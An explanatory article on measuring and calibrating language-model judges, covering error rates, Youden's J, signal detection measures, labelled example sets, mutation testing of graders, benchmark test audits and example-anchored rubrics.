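# Calibrating LLM judges on known good and bad examples, and penalising graders that pass nearly everything

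## Automated judges and the two errors they make

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades work, usually that of another AI system. Its operator gives it a task, a response and the criteria the response should meet. It returns a verdict, which may be a pass or a fail, a score, or a choice between two responses. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Here, "judge" means the model together with its prompt, its written criteria (the rubric), its settings and the code that reads its output, since changing any of these can change the verdicts. "Grader" is a broader term that also covers people, test suites and ordinary programs.

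In benchmarking, a judge marks a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the share it passes becomes the model's score. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that these scores feed directly into decisions about whether to release a model. Judges also supply rewards in training, where a model learns to produce more of whatever the judge marks highly. Other judges monitor systems already in use. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes one that decides whether each step of a running system can go ahead, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions code review, content moderation and compliance review.

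LLM judges are attractive mostly because human graders are slow and expensive, and AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. Older automatic methods are cheap but crude. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program that looks for an exact match with a reference answer will reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

Judges can also be very accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to mark answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied, and found that the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because most of the "true" labels were set by consensus among the same judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies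 that used an LLM judge had explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### One answer at a time, or two

A pointwise judge grades each response on its own. A pairwise judge receives two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in pairwise judges, lists model evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the potential uses of pairwise judging. Some designs also give the judge a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge may not know the facts.

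Pairwise judging has its own faults, such as a bias towards whichever response comes first, but a pairwise judge cannot pass everything, because preferring one response means rejecting the other. However, its verdict doesn't show whether either response is good enough, which is what a training reward, a safety gate or a marked exam usually needs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes this point about reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. A pointwise judge can pass every response it is given, so the discussion from here on is mainly about pointwise judging. If a pointwise judge gives a score, say from 1 to 10, a cut-off turns it into a pass or a fail, and the definitions below apply to the judge and its cut-off together.

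### The confusion table

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad, and suppose somebody has settled which are which without the judge's help. The share of good answers, here 0.90, is the base rate. A judge can make two errors on such a batch. A false pass is a bad answer that the judge passes, and a false fail is a good answer that it fails. One fairly competent judge might sort the answers like this:

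| | 900 good answers | 100 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 810 correct passes | 20 false passes |
| Judge fails | 90 false fails | 80 correct fails |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 810 of 900, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Each rate comes from a single column of the table, so changing the mix of good and bad answers does not by itself alter either one. These definitions treat a pass as the positive verdict. Some papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, treat a rejection as positive, which swaps the two terms, so anyone comparing figures across papers first has to check which verdict each paper treats as positive.

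Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that dates from 1950, combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the judge in the table, J is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. J also equals the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass (0.90 − 0.20). A perfect judge has a J of 1. A J of 0 means that good and bad answers pass at the same rate. A negative J means that the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones, so swapping its verdicts would make it useful.

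A judge that passes everything would pass all 900 good answers and all 100 bad ones, giving it a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. Its accuracy would still be 90%, because it would be right about 900 of the 1,000 answers. The competent judge is right about 810 + 80 = 890, or 89%, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that catches no bad answers.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common good and bad answers are, and in this batch specificity gets a weight of only one tenth. With 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, the competent judge would be 85% accurate and the other 50%. The ranking flips at a base rate of 8/9, just under the 0.90 of the example. J stays at 0.70 and 0 throughout. (Other summary measures, such as F1 and Cohen's kappa, have troubles of their own.)

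J is not always enough to choose between judges, because it gives equal weight to the two error rates, however much harm each error does. Of the 170 answers that the competent judge fails, 90 are good, and somebody may have to redo or re-read them.

Real judges with similar accuracy make different errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 judge designs, whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. False passes made up 81.3% of the errors with a bare prompt, but 52.4% with a long and detailed one. On the questions where the designs agreed almost unanimously, three of the models made only false fails, while another made only false passes.

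*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, includes a full confusion table for its judge, with human annotations as the true labels. The judge and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge alone accepted 0.9% and the humans alone accepted 10.8%, so nearly all of the judge's errors are false fails. Agreement is 88.3%, close to that of the competent judge above, but the table implies a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.97 and a J of 0.82.

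### From error rates to a pass rate

In ordinary use nobody knows which answers are good. The operator sees only the pass rate, the share of answers that the judge passes. Passes come from two places. Good answers make up a share of the batch equal to the base rate, and the judge passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Bad answers make up the rest, and the judge passes a fraction of those equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives:

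pass rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the competent judge, the pass rate is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.83, which matches the 830 passes in the table but is lower than the 90% of answers that are good. In the legal study, the same arithmetic gives a pass rate of 62.1%, while the humans accepted 72.0%.

The errors can also make the pass rate too high. If only half the answers were good, the competent judge would pass 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge of this kind generally overstates the quality of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. The two errors cancel out when the share of good answers is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is two thirds for the competent judge.

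Collecting the terms in the base rate puts the equation in a second form:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × base rate

Collot and colleagues conclude that the gap between two systems' pass rates is J times the gap between their base rates. The competent judge gives systems with base rates of 0.90 and 0.80 pass rates of 83% and 76%, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven. The judge that passes everything gives both systems 100%.

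The equation has one known, the pass rate, and three unknowns, so we can infer very little from a pass rate alone. A pass rate of 83% could come from the competent judge with 90% good answers, a perfect judge with 83% good answers, or a judge that passes 83% of answers at random. To tell these apart, we need the judge's error rates, measured on answers of known quality. We also have to assume that rates measured on one batch hold for the next. The equation always holds for a single batch with that batch's own error rates, but a judge may well be more easily fooled by one system than by another.

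### Leniency and discrimination

A judge can pass a lot of bad work for two reasons. It may discriminate poorly, rating bad answers much like good ones, or it may be lenient, telling them apart fairly well but passing anything above a very low bar. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the perception of faint stimuli, measures discrimination and leniency separately.

In the theory's simplest form, each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is good. Good answers give more on average, but both kinds vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The judge passes every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means a lenient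 judge and a positive c a strict one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which with "pass" as the positive verdict become:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. (Papers in this tradition often call d′ simply "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the share of good answers passed.)

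In this example, three judges with the same d′ of 1.81 grade the batch of 900 good and 100 bad answers. The first two use a pair of rates from *Binary diagnostic tests*, teaching notes on medical statistics.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | c | J | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.38 | 0.60 | 64% | 72% |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.60 | 84% | 88% |
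| Very lenient | 0.99 | 0.28 | −1.50 | 0.27 | 97% | 92% |

The strict and lenient judges are equally good at telling good answers from bad, but their pass rates differ by twenty percentage points. The third judge uses the same evidence with a much lower threshold for passing. It is the most accurate of the three on this batch, even though it passes nearly three quarters of the bad answers.

A low J can therefore mean poor evidence or a badly placed threshold. A new cut-off or firmer instructions may be enough to fix the threshold, but a judge with a low d′ needs better information or a better underlying model. Misplaced thresholds are probably common, because an off-the-shelf model applies the pass/fail boundary it learned in training, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* observes that this boundary rarely matches the one the user intends.

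Experiments show that a judge's threshold can shift without a clear change in its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues had five models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Thresholds can also become more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that plausible explanations shifted the average criterion of 14 judges towards acceptance without a clear change in average d′.

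The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two curves have equal spread, which may not hold. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix adds half an answer to each cell of the confusion table, but on the 1,000-answer batch it gives a d′ of about 0.7 to the judge that passes everything, although that judge's verdicts carry no information. J needs neither the assumption nor the fix, so it is the safer figure to report, and d′ and c can help explain it.

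### Two meanings of calibration

In much of machine learning, calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, of the answers a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of being right, about 90% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

A well-calibrated judge may still be poor at telling good answers from bad ones. A judge that gave each of the 1,000 answers a 90% chance of being good would be perfectly calibrated and would have a J of 0. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a milder case when measuring the confidence of small language models in their own trivia answers. Of two models compared at the same setting, the one with the lower calibration error was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

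From here on, calibrating a judge means running it on examples of known quality, measuring its two error rates, and then adjusting either the judge or the scores it reports, much as one would calibrate a weighing scale. Lee and colleagues use the word this way in "calibration dataset", their term for a set of responses that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge. Other papers call this a golden set, though "labelled set" is a plainer name.

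## Collecting examples known to be good and known to be bad

A labelled set needs both good and bad examples, because the good ones measure a judge's sensitivity and the bad ones its specificity. The operator first writes down what a pass requires, then gathers good and bad work from the kind of task the judge will grade. People decide each label without seeing the judge's verdict. The operator then holds back some of the examples before anyone starts adjusting the judge.

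The calibration set can contain far more bad work than the graded system normally produces, because each of the judge's error rates depends on only one kind of example, good or bad. If 90% of a system's answers are good, somebody would have to read about 1,000 random ones to find 100 bad ones. Looking for bad work elsewhere, or making it, is usually less work.

### Sources of good work

The easiest known good example to collect is the reference solution that comes with many tasks. If a judge marks it as failing, the judge's prompt is probably broken or the rubric is impossible to satisfy. A passing mark proves little if the judge's prompt contains the same solution, because the judge then only has to match two identical texts.

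Work that experts have accepted, such as merged code, is closer to what the judge will see. It is often untidy but good enough, so it shows whether the judge rejects adequate work over small flaws. Reviewers miss defects, though, so accepted work is worth reviewing again before it goes into the set of good examples.

The most useful good examples are correct answers that look very different from the reference. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, found that its three best judges sometimes failed correct competition-maths solutions because the notation or derivation was unusual. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* could fail factually correct but underspecified legal answers that human raters would accept. A set of reference solutions would not reveal either fault. An operator can get more varied examples by asking several people or models to do the same task separately,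 then checking the results without the judge, for example by running the code.

### Sources of bad work

Blank answers, refusals and answers to a different question take almost no effort to produce as known bad examples, and they can also serve as anchors in a rubric. A grader that passes a blank answer is broken, so checking for this should come first. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a similar check in ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents rebuild a program they can run but not read. Every test has to pass the original program and fail a dummy one.

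Too many easy bad examples, such as blank pages, will make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a set has 100 bad answers, of which 80 are blank or off-topic and 20 are near-misses, meaning answers that are right except for one thing that matters. A judge that catches all 80 easy ones and 5 of the near-misses has a specificity of 0.85. If the graded system's bad answers are nearly all near-misses, the judge will catch only about a quarter of them in use. Capable systems rarely produce blank answers, so near-misses should make up most of the bad examples, and the operator should report specificity separately for each kind.

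Work that experts have rejected can supply bad examples that have real faults and are already labelled. But an expert may have rejected a piece for a reason outside the rubric, such as lateness or duplication, so the operator needs to know why each piece was rejected. Older rejected work may also contain mistakes that current systems no longer make.

Recent failures of the graded system are the bad examples closest to what the judge will face. Judges often do badly on them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation, cites earlier work in which judges rejected less than 25% of bad answers. It also separates errors visible within one turn from errors that appear only when comparing several turns. A set of isolated replies would contain no errors of the second kind.

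If the operator collects only the failures that the judge has already caught, the set will leave out the ones it misses. Complaints may not reveal them either. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, observe that students complain loudly when an autograder rejects code they think is correct, but tend to keep quiet when it accepts bad code. To find the missed failures, somebody has to read a random sample of the work that passed.

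It also helps to keep a small pool of severe failures that no acceptable judge would pass. MagicSchool, an education company, had 21 automated judges whose false alarms were overwhelming the people who reviewed them. The company made the judges more lenient and used such a pool to check that they still caught the worst cases (*When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 2026).

The last source of examples is good work with a single planted error. The operator knows exactly what is wrong and where, and can pair the altered copy with the original, which differs only in that error. The main weakness is that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes systems actually make.

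### Mutation testing

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. They call the method mutation testing and the altered programs mutants. It has four steps:

1. Take a solution that is known to be correct.
2. Change one thing in it.
3. Confirm that the change matters, for example by finding an input on which the two versions give different results.
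4. Give the mutant to the grader and see whether the grader rejects it.

A grader's mutation score is the share of mutants it rejects, which is its specificity on planted faults. The same steps work on prose if the third step becomes a check that the altered statement is now false, or that the answer no longer does what the task required.

Challen and Nordick built this into a program that marks beginners' code at the University of Illinois. An instructor writes a description and a reference solution, and the program compares each student's code with the reference on random inputs. To decide how many inputs it needs, the program makes mutants of the reference, using a library of 37 kinds of change. In one exercise, the student must check whether three integers are in strictly increasing order. One mutant replaces a "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and another drops half of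 the condition. The program needed 21 sets of inputs to reject all nine mutants.

Sometimes a mutant passes the tests. In another exercise the right answer is "true" only for the numbers 88 and 888, which random inputs will almost never include, so the instructor has to add them by hand. The program also treats the starter code that students receive as a known bad example, in case it already solves the problem. By the time of the paper, the course had 771 exercises of this kind and had never dropped a quiz question because of inaccurate marking. But students rarely complain when a wrong answer is accepted, so this is better evidence about false fails than about false passes.

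### Mutants that turn out to be correct

Some changes meant to introduce a bug don't affect what a program does. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" gives the same answer. Software engineers call the changed program an equivalent mutant, and a grader is right to pass it. If 10 of 100 supposedly bad examples are really good, a perfect judge will appear to have a specificity of 0.90. An operator who adjusts the judge to catch those ten will teach it to reject good work.

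Language models can produce more realistic mutants than a fixed list of changes can, but they don't always make the change they describe. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that explained in detail the fault it was adding to a plotting library but changed only a comment. In the same paper, three models voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the original, and their vote matched human labels on 98 of 100 randomly chosen mutants. That is encouraging, but if equivalent mutants are rare, the vote could miss many of them and still reach 98% agreement. Challen and Nordick leave the decision to the instructor, who sees each surviving mutant and can mark it as harmless.

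### SWE-ABS: mutants of real bug fixes

Yu and colleagues used mutation to test the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a code change, or patch, for each issue and succeeds if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. The projects' developers wrote the tests for each issue to check one particular fix.

The researchers first had GPT-5 write extra tests, including some for relevant code that no existing test ran. GPT-5 then wrote up to two mutants of each reference patch, with instructions to make them subtly wrong but still able to pass the original tests. If a wrong mutant also passed the extra tests, GPT-5 wrote a new test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test. In one issue, a file reader needed to accept the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepted only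 "NO" and "no", and it passed the original tests because they included no other spelling.

Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Most of the improvement came from writing more tests. Before the mutation stage, the new tests caught at least one bad patch on 198 of the 500 issues, and mutation raised this to 251. Two of the researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Many of the 100 were therefore near-misses of the kind a labelled set needs.

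The stronger tests also rejected some valid solutions. When the researchers read through the results for all 500 issues, they found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the reference patch that a valid solution need not share. They corrected these tests before reporting their final figures. GPT-5 had already tried twice to remove such tests, so automatic checks were not enough to catch them all.

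### TestSuiteBench: mutants that break one requirement

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used mutants, which are deliberately broken versions of a program, to measure how well AI agents write tests. The agents received a detailed written specification of each of 165 open-source command-line programs, but not the program itself, and had to write a full set of tests for it. The researchers ran each set on the original program and on an average of 74 mutants, each designed to break a single requirement. The mutants were narrow enough that 73% of them failed exactly one of the project's reference tests.

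The first column of figures below gives the share of an agent's tests that the correct program passes. The second gives the share of mutants that those valid tests catch.

| Model behind the agent | Valid tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
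| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Opus's tests catch nearly 50% more mutants than Sol's, but the two models would look about equally good if their tests were checked only against a correct program. When Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Tests usually missed mutants because they left out a combination of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, and Sol's tests missed a mutant that ignored the second file because they only ever supplied one.

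The study also shows how mutants can become artificial. Without guidance, the agent that made them sometimes copied values from a reference test, producing a program that failed only for three particular website names. Egashira and colleagues told it to change the underlying logic instead, and removed cases like this in an audit. Even so, they say their mutants may not reflect the distribution of real faults. A mutation score therefore helps show which kinds of error a grader misses, but the operator still needs real failures to estimate how much bad work the grader will pass.

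### When the reference or the test is wrong

A reference solution can have bugs, which carry over to every label that depends on it. Egashira and colleagues had to remove reference tests that expected a program to crash at a particular line of its source code. A grader can also treat an accidental feature of the reference as a requirement and fail good solutions that lack it.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests were too strict about how the solution worked, and in 18.8% they checked for things the description never mentioned. One set of tests tried to import a function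 called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a valid solution that didn't happen to use that name would fail immediately.

OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed. An audit has to sample both passes and failures to find both kinds of grading error. OpenAI looked at failures and found good work that the tests had rejected, while Yu and colleagues looked at passes on the same benchmark and found bad work that the tests had accepted.

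OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they pass incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or the tests were too narrow.

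Labels can also be wrong because they record something other than what the judge was asked to check. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges that check answers against source documents. Its labels recorded only whether an answer repeated a particular false claim that the experimenters had tried to induce. The judges failed some answers that avoided the claim, which looked like false fails. When people reviewed 25 of these, 22 contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. The operator should reread the example before blaming a judge for a disagreement.

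### Independent labels and real disagreement

At least two people should label each example without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers rated answers independently, with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.88. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and each formed a view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. This order matters because a reviewer who sees a confident verdict first may go along with it.

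The engineers in that audit marked 249 tasks as broken. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the other review chose in 4.1%. AI agents that help to label a set may well overlook the same weaknesses that lead a judge to pass bad work.

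When two people label an example differently, a third can decide between the labels and write down why. OpenAI escalated its disagreements in a similar way. The written reasons are worth keeping because several disputes over the same point usually mean the criteria are unclear.

Other disputes have no right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items that one person could reasonably rate in more than one way, because context is missing or a criterion such as "toxic" is vague. Most labelling schemes still make the rater choose one option, which hides the problem. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% think both are. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, 35% of raters will answer "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". Half of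 the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, but nobody could work that out from the forced choices alone.

A judge may settle unclear cases differently from people, which can distort the choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When they instead measured how consistently each judge's decisions to block or allow content matched people's, Mistral Small came first and Claude did 30% worse. They did not have people's full sets of reasonable ratings, so they reconstructed them from forced choices under a range of assumptions. The size of the effect depends on those assumptions, but the judges clearly differed in how they settled unclear cases.

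They mainly advise telling raters what to do when more than one answer is reasonable, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that is impossible, raters can mark every option they consider reasonable. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, it helps to collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items worked nearly as well as a full set. If only forced-choice ratings are available, they recommend comparing the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of people's ratings, instead of reducing each item to a majority label.

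If experts could reasonably label an example in a pass/fail set either way, a grader's verdict on it cannot count as a false pass or a false fail. The operator can add a rule that settles the label, such as "fail if in doubt", or move the example to a separate group. Deleting every disputed example would make the set too easy again, because experts often disagree about near-misses.

### How many bad examples

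If a judge catches all 30 of 30 bad examples, its measured specificity is 1, but a somewhat worse judge could have been lucky. A judge with a true specificity of s catches n independent examples in a row with probability sⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of s at which this probability falls to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Bad examples, all caught | 95% lower bound on specificity | Share of bad work it might still pass |
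|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.970 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.990 | 1.0% |

If a judge makes no errors on n examples, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 3/n. *Eval-Pair Matrix* found no clear false fails among its 25 reviewed answers, and uses the rule to show that the rate could still be as high as about 12%. To show that its specificity is at least 0.95, a judge has to catch 59 out of 59 bad examples. A single miss lowers the bound noticeably, and catching 29 out of 30 gives only about 0.85. The same arithmetic applies to good examples and sensitivity.

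Thirty bad examples are enough to expose a judge that passes nearly everything, but too few to show that a judge misses only 1% or 2% of errors. How to divide a limited labelling budget between good and bad examples depends on how the operator will use the error rates.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same kind of bad work that the judge will grade. Three hundred mutants of ten solutions provide much less evidence than 300 separate failures. For one issue in SWE-bench Verified, 25 patches made the same mistake of not converting the password to text, and all passed because the original test tried only passwords that were already text. A grader that catches one of those patches will probably catch them all, so they should count as roughly one example. The bound also applies separately to each type of error, so ten examples of a rare but serious type leave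 a lot of uncertainty about that type.

### Tuning examples and held-back examples

An operator who tries several prompts and keeps the best one is choosing partly on luck. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true specificity of 0.90. Each has a 4.2% chance of catching all 30 bad examples. If their results were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one got a perfect score. In practice the versions would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the winner's score would still be higher on average than its true specificity.

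The remedy is to divide the set before starting. The operator uses one part to adjust the prompt, the rubric and the cut-off, then runs the final judge once on the held-back part to measure its error rates. Everything derived from the same task, including the reference solution, its mutants and any alternative answers, should stay in the same part. Otherwise the final test may contain near-copies of the tuning examples. If the operator changes the prompt after a disappointing result, the held-back examples have become tuning examples and the next measurement needs new ones. The sample sizes in the table above refer only to the held-back part.

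The judge may have seen the answers to a public set of examples in training. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI was concerned about models that solve the tasks, but a judge that has memorised the same material could recognise a reference solution without assessing it. It might also spot a planted error only because it differs from the memorised text. Its error rates would then be lower on the public set than on new work. OpenAI recommends putting published test sets behind a password and marking them with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers filter a file out of their training data. Private examples are safer still,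 and a few dozen recent ones are enough for a useful check on a public set. If a judge does much better on the public examples than on private ones of similar difficulty, it may have memorised the answers.

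## Writing rubrics anchored to examples

If a judge does badly on the labelled set, the rubric may be at fault. A criterion such as "the answer is of good quality" leaves the judge to decide what counts as good, and its standard may be very generous. An anchor gives the judge something concrete to compare the response with, such as a reference answer, an example or a number. The people who label the examples need anchors too, because vague wording causes them the same trouble.

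### Anchors before language models

Exam boards have long used "anchor papers" to keep essay markers consistent. These are real essays that senior markers pick as typical of each score. The other markers study them before they start and refer back to them as they work. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used sets of school essays whose rubrics came with 10 to 18 example essays.

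Managers who appraise staff have a similar problem, because one manager may call "good" what another calls "average". In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales, which attach descriptions of actual behaviour to points on the scale. They developed it with nurses. One group wrote examples of good and bad behaviour for each quality they wanted to rate, and another group then said which quality each example illustrated. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that people placed inconsistently. The same check works for a judge's rubric. If a second expert would not give an anchor the score it is meant to illustrate, the anchor will probably confuse the judge too.

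*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade written legal answers, reports that rubrics make human markers more consistent, especially when the rubrics come with examples or training. In one German mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. Some differences remain because markers can still vary in severity and interpret the same criterion differently.

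### Forms of anchor in a judge's prompt

An anchor can take several forms, and one prompt may use them all:

- An official answer, which the judge compares with the response.
- A description of what earns each grade.
- A passing and a failing example of the same criterion, as close to the boundary as possible.
- A numerical tolerance, such as "within 5% of the reference value".

*CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) combines grade descriptions with tolerances. Its judge marks AI systems that interpret heart recordings, and one criterion is whether the measurements a system cites are real. The top grade of 4 requires numbers within about 25% of the measured value. A number 25–50% off gets a 3, and one more than 50% off gets a 2. If the true heart rate is 60, a system that reports 70 can get a 4, while one that reports 80 gets a 3.

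Even this careful rubric has overlapping grades. The lowest grade is for values that are made up or wrong by a factor of two, so a reported rate of 120 fits the descriptions of both 2 and 1. An operator can find overlaps like this by trying a few numbers on the rubric before giving it to the judge. On whole-patient assessments, which had their own grade descriptions, the judge agreed with the cardiologists about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.74 and 0.66, against 0.67). That result is for the judge as a whole, so it does not show how much the descriptions contributed.

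### Rewriting a vague criterion

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) gives "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as an example of a bad criterion for the task "Summarize the study". The judge is left to decide what "clear" and "sufficiently" mean. The criterion also leaves out accuracy, so a fluent summary of the wrong result could get full marks.

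Suppose the study is a trial in which 240 adults with insomnia used either a sleep app or a printed leaflet. The app users fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average, and a third of the participants dropped out. The vague criterion could become six questions with yes-or-no answers:

| Does the summary... | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| say how many people took part? | "240 adults" | "a group of adults" |
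| name both treatments? | "a sleep app or a leaflet" | "a sleep app" |
| give the direction and size of the main result, within 25%? | "fell asleep 12 minutes sooner" | "slept better" |
| give a limitation specific to this study? | "a third dropped out" | "more research is needed" |
| explain its technical terms? | "sleep latency, the time taken to fall asleep" | "SOL fell by 12 minutes" |
| avoid claims the study does not support? | "may help people fall asleep" | "cures insomnia" |

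A summary passes if all six answers are yes. One borderline summary reads, "A trial of 240 adults compared a sleep app with a leaflet. App users fell asleep about ten minutes sooner, but many people dropped out." Under the old criterion, one judge might fail it as imprecise and another pass it as readable. Under the new criteria, it passes. Ten minutes is 17% below the true figure, which is within the tolerance, and the dropouts are a limitation of this particular study. If the summary had said only that app users fell asleep "sooner", it would have failed on the size of the result.

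Some answers will still fall between the anchors, such as a summary that gives the result as a percentage that appears nowhere in the study. People then have to decide the case, and can add it to the rubric as a new example. Nagl recommends keeping numbered versions of a rubric and regrading earlier work whenever a criterion changes, because otherwise two identical answers could get different verdicts.

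The new criteria may also be too strict. A good summary may not have to state the number of participants, depending on who will read it. If experts have accepted summaries that leave the number out, the criterion will produce false fails, and the labelled set should reveal them.

Negative wording can also lead a judge to record the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a medical criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that a response consisting of such questions should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. It is safer to word every criterion so that "yes" counts in the response's favour, and to test each one on an obvious pass and an obvious failure.

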